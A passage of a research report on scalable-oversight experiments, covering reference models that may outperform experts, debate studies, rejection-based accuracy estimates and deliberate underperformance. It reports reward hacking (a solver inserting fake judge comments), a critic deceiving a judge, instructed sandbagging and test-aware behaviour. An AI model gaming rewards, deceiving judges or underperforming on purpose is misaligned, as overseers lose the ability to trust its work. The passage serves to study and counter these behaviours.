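A statistical program will still estimate $c$, but only by making an assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to elaboration. In one controlled test where that assumption was true by design, with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the correction raised the share of the five best answers that the ranking found from 50% to 82%. The benefit shrank as quality and elaboration became more correlated, and the correction became harmful at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup. The correlation in oversight experiments can easily be higher, since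 training may make answers both longer and more complete.

One solution is to have people label a few answers and use the correction only if it brings the judge's ranking closer to theirs. With at least ten labelled answers, this test never wrongly approved the correction in 6,000 decisions, although Xu and colleagues say the true error rate could be as high as 6%. The other solution is to write the same content in both a terse and an elaborate version. Only the elaboration then differs, so the comparisons reveal the bias. This is harder with answers from a trained model, because an editor who shortens a medical answer may also remove something the patient needs to know.

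## What if the reference model knows more than the available experts?

Researchers who check a reference model against expert labels assume that the experts are right. If the model is better than the experts, either could be wrong when they disagree, and the agreement rate no longer shows how good the model is. If the experts are right on 80% of yes/no items, a perfect model would agree with them on only 80% of the items, while a worse model that repeated all of their mistakes would agree with them on every item.

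If experts are right on 80% of 1,000 yes/no items and the reference is right on 95%, with independent errors, the two disagree on 230 items, and the reference is right on 190 of those. Researchers who treat the experts' labels as the truth would count all 230 as the reference's errors. Using these labels to correct an overseer's score would make the score less accurate. An overseer with a true accuracy of 70% and independent errors scores 68% against the reference, and prediction-powered inference would lower that to 62%.

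Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with medical exam questions in *FindTheFlaws*. Two clinicians answered each of 319 questions, and on 97 of them neither chose the answer in the official key. The clinicians or the key might have been wrong, or the mostly UK-based clinicians might have followed different standards from the American exam. Recchia and colleagues sensibly left the 97 questions out of their results, but a model that knew more than the clinicians might have shown it on exactly those questions.

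### Where do models match or beat experts?

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared Doctorina, a clinical AI system, with eight physicians on primary-care cases. Doctorina's first diagnosis matched the study's reference diagnosis more often than any physician's did, by 6.7 to 46.7 percentage points. Each comparison covered only 28 to 30 cases, so the smallest lead was about two cases. Results on primary-care cases are also weak evidence about how Doctorina would compare with specialists working in their own field.

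*FindTheFlaws* covers more fields. It contains long solutions, some correct and some flawed, with expert notes on the errors:

- Adversarial MedQA has medical exam questions with explanations by GPT-4, which got 80% of the original set wrong.
- GPQA Diamond Plus has graduate-level science questions. Experts, most of them with PhDs, revised the flawed solutions so that they would fool non-experts.
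- Modified TheoremQA has problems from mathematics, science and finance, with errors planted in the solutions.
- Python650 has programming problems with working and faulty programs, plus arguments about whether each program works.
- CELS has model-written arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, with expert verdicts on every sentence.

In a later version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested models up to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The models first had to tell correct material from flawed (scored by F1) and then name the error in the flawed material (scored by accuracy). The table compares the best model with human experts who had not produced the labels, except on Python650, where one annotator's work served as the standard for the other's:

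| Dataset | Telling correct from flawed: best model | Experts | Naming the error: best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 94 | 55 | 80 | 34 |
| Python650, programs | 98 | 98 | – | – |
| Python650, arguments | 97 | 89 | 77 | 60 |
| CELS Law | 90 | 91 | 82 | 59 |
| CELS Surgery | 94 | 94 | 82 | 85 |
| CELS Lojban | 90 | 92 | 87 | 87 |

The large medical gap probably overstates the models' advantage. MedQA has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen its answers in training. The models were also compared with single clinicians, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that several clinicians together might have done better. The experts' lead at naming errors in surgery is no more certain, since it rests on 39 flawed sentences.

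Lojban shows how quickly an expert's lead can disappear. In the March 2025 version, the best model scored 77 at telling correct sentences from flawed ones, while the expert scored 92. OpenAI released o3 the following month, and it scored 90, the only model tested that matched the expert. All of these models are now more than a year old, so newer ones may have erased experts' remaining leads.

Experts may have kept a larger lead over models in open-ended work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes creative writing and experiment design as areas where models lag behind their performance on checkable tasks. It is also hardest to establish whether the expert or the model is better in these areas.

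### Tasks that a program can check

Researchers can avoid this problem by using tasks on which a program determines what is correct. Two debate studies from 2026 did this, so they needed neither experts nor a reference model to score the overseer.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May, a strong model proposes a solution and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. The tasks are 976 programming problems, where a correct solution passes a set of tests, and 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, where it exactly matches a hidden grid. The researchers compared consultancy, in which only the proposer argues for its solution, with debate, in which the strong model also plays a critic that can agree or disagree.

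The critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. The critic helped mainly by reducing the number of wrong solutions that judges accepted. Almost all of this benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

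In those three pairings, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. A judge who copied the critic would have done about as well, so the scores alone don't show that the judge's checking added anything.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style maths problems, with rewards from a weaker judge. In the debate runs, the same model also learned to play a critic, which earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The answer key was used to measure progress but not in the debate training.

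Without a critic, the solver's reward rose but its accuracy eventually fell. It learned tricks such as inserting fake comments from the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained correlated with the key for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the model trained without debate and the one trained on the answer key. This result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured.

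Answers checked by a program can also be wrong. A language model wrote the test cases for the programming problems in the May study, and debates on another coding benchmark exposed tests that didn't match the task description. But researchers can inspect and rerun a test, so they can usually tell whether the test or the solution is wrong.

### Scoring the same experiment twice

If an experiment has an answer key, researchers can also measure how much a reference model would have distorted its results. They score the overseer against the key, then score it again against labels that a reference model gave the same answers without seeing the key. The difference between the two scores is the distortion.

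It matters most whether the distortion is the same for each protocol. In this invented example, the reference is wrong on 6% of the answers:

| Protocol | Score by key | Reference's errors that the judge repeats | Score by reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 70% | Half | 70% |
| Debate | 80% | All | 86% |

Debate improves the judge by 10 points when scored against the answer key, but by 16 points when scored against the reference model. This could happen if the critic and the reference model made the same mistakes and the judge adopted the critic's view. The May study would be a good place to look for this effect, because its successful judges ended up so close to their critics.

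In a training experiment, researchers could score every saved version of the model twice, once with the reference and once with the answer key. If the reference's score peaks later than the key's, a team relying on the reference would train for too long. The comparison would also show whether the reference makes more mistakes as training changes the answers, which a single check before training cannot reveal.

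The measured distortion may not apply to open-ended tasks. A reference can often solve a maths problem itself and compare results, but it can't check a research plan that way. When the reference is unsure, it may rely on length or confident wording, and the overseer may do the same, so their errors could overlap more. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when there is no objective answer.

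Distortion may differ even between checkable tasks. In the May study, judges' errors on the ARC puzzles mostly came from adopting the proposer's view of the problem, while their errors on programming problems mostly came from taking shortcuts. A team could measure distortion on several kinds of checkable task, but if the results varied widely, the team would have little basis for predicting distortion on an open-ended task.

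### Showing experts the model's argument

Experts may recognise a correct argument that they could not have produced themselves. They could first record a blind verdict and their confidence in it. Where that verdict differs from the reference model's, they could then read the model's argument and decide again. If an expert finds a step they had missed and can verify it, their first verdict was probably wrong.

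But experts can also change their minds because a wrong argument is persuasive. To measure this, researchers can include questions with known answers and show experts arguments for both correct and wrong answers. The deceptive solutions in GPQA Diamond Plus could serve as the arguments for wrong answers.

Say that experts who start with the wrong answer accept a correct argument 80% of the time, and experts who start with the right answer accept a wrong argument 30% of the time. In the main experiment, they switch to the model's answer in 14 of 20 disagreements, or 70%. If the model is right in a share $p$ of these disagreements, then

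$$0.8p + 0.3(1 - p) = 0.7$$

so $p$ is 0.8, and the model was probably right in about 16 of the 20. But if the model's own wrong arguments are more convincing than the planted ones and succeed 60% of the time, the same 14 switches imply that it was right in only 10. The estimate depends heavily on finding control arguments that are as persuasive as the model's.

*FindTheFlaws* provides some evidence about how experts react to a model's argument, though its verdicts were not blind. The clinicians could read GPT-4's explanation while answering the medical questions, and spent a median of 29 minutes on each. Before the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues warned them that the model got only 20% of the set right. One clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, while agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians, who shared the second set of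 verdicts, showed almost no change. The questions differed before and after the warning, so the warning may not have caused the first clinician's improvement.

Correct arguments can also fail to persuade. In one test, the August study used the answer key to train the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately, but improved slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. That judge was a language model, and human experts may be easier or harder to convince. Either way, an expert's doubt doesn't show that the reference is wrong.

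### Asking specialists what they can rule out

A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out a heart problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial answers.

Their method uses multiple-choice questions on which each of $K$ options belongs to a different specialist's field. For each question, researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer is that specialist's option. A "yes" gives the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one option. The researchers then calculate $\hat{q}$, the share of "no" questions on which the model did not choose the rejected option, and estimate its accuracy as

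$$\hat{A} = (K - 1)\hat{q} - (K - 2)$$

The model can choose a correctly rejected option only when it is wrong. It has then chosen one of the $K - 1$ wrong options, and because the specialist was picked at random, the chance that this is the rejected one is $1/(K - 1)$. Multiplying the number of times the model chose a rejected option by $K - 1$ therefore gives an estimate of how many questions it got wrong. If it chose a rejected option on 20 of 300 four-option questions, it probably got about 60 wrong, so its estimated accuracy is 80%.

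Rejections carry less information than full answers. To match the precision of one correct label, researchers need $1 + (K - 2)/A$ rejections, where $K$ is the number of answer options and $A$ is the model's true accuracy. That is 3.5 rejections with four options and 80% accuracy, and 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

The experiments show the same pattern. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, estimates of GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 300 rejections averaged 77.0% over three runs, close to the 78.0% from the full answer key, but their standard deviation was 12.5 points. Combining 300 full labels with a larger number of rejections also gave 78.0%, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. On 496 Japanese company reports from 16 industries, rejections alone gave 10.8%, while full labels gave 19.4%. The typical standard deviation for rejections was 16.5 points.

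Yin and colleagues also used the method to guide an automated search for better ways of combining model calls. The resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on three tests, though the researchers tried two versions of the score and reported whichever worked better.

No specialists took part in any of these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the "yes" and "no" answers from existing keys, so they tested the statistics but not whether real specialists can rule out options reliably. If specialists wrongly rejected 10% of the correct options they were asked about, a model with 80% accuracy on four-option questions would be estimated at about 73%, and a perfect model at about 90%.

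The method suits a reference model that knows more than any single specialist, as long as the specialists together cover all the options. It can also measure an overseer's accuracy without a reference model. It estimates average accuracy but doesn't show which of the model's answers are right. Researchers would also first need to turn open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions.

### Choosing tasks on which experts still lead

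The experts in a sandwiching experiment only need to be better than the overseen model, which doesn't have to be the newest one. Researchers can therefore keep using human experts by testing an older or smaller model.

Recchia and colleagues recommend several of their datasets for oversight experiments because the models' scores are spread out. Llama 3.3 70B scored 35% at naming errors in Lojban arguments, o3-mini scored 72% and the human expert scored 87%. Llama could serve as the overseer and o3-mini as the overseen model, with the expert annotations as the standard. The medical questions would suit this design less well if individual clinicians served as the experts, since clinicians named only 34% of errors and o3-mini named 66%. Researchers would have to use the dataset's combined labels instead.

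The annotations mark which material is flawed and describe each error, so researchers can check whether an overseer rejected a bad solution for the right reason. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o told correct solutions from flawed ones about as well as several other models, but was much worse at naming the first error. An overseer like that might look competent in an experiment that recorded only its verdicts.

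Even here, models did some tasks in place of experts. A Claude model judged whether each error a model named matched the one the experts had described, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that this judge may favour certain styles of explanation. The expert baselines for naming errors in the science and maths sets came from o3, which saw the correct and flawed solutions side by side.

The CELS evaluation also excludes sentences the reviewers disagreed on, which removes the difficult cases where oversight might be most useful. A protocol that helps Llama supervise o3-mini may still fail with a much stronger model.

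### Does the reference answer as well as it can?

So far, we have assumed that the reference model tries to give the right answer and sometimes fails. A capable model can also perform below its ability, and a researcher may not be able to tell.

Sometimes the cause is how the task is set up. In the May debate study, researchers reviewed a set of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts. The model had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of them when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. A reference that can read other models' arguments might also do less of its own checking. The prompt can also affect results. A simpler prompt improved one judge's performance without a critic, which cut the measured benefit of debate from 14.0 points to 7.3. Researchers can test for such effects by hiding the arguments from the reference and trying several prompts.

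A model might also hold back deliberately. In the August study, researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers, and at first it often did. Sometimes it revealed this with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then rewarded it for convincing the judge, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the instruction.

A critic instructed to mislead a weakened judge didn't recover in this way. It kept inventing errors, and the judge kept believing them. The solver had usually earned more by being right, but the critic could still win by deceiving the judge. A reference model in an oversight experiment normally isn't rewarded for being right, so the experiment wouldn't train it out of such behaviour.

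The researchers call these instructions a mild test and leave learned misbehaviour for future work. They cite a 2024 study in which researchers trained models to behave deceptively, and the behaviour survived safety training. Neither that study nor the debate experiments show a reference model choosing on its own to underperform.

If the reference model behaved differently when it recognised a test, a separate set of expert-checked questions could make it look more reliable than it is. To prevent this, researchers can have the model label every item first and then choose a random sample for the experts to check. Because the sample is chosen after the labelling, the model can't treat those items differently.

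Random sampling doesn't help if the reference gives wrong answers only where the experts can't catch them. Researchers can mix in difficult questions whose answers a program can verify, written in the same style as the rest. Good performance on these is evidence against deliberate underperformance, but only to the extent that the reference can't tell them from the other questions.
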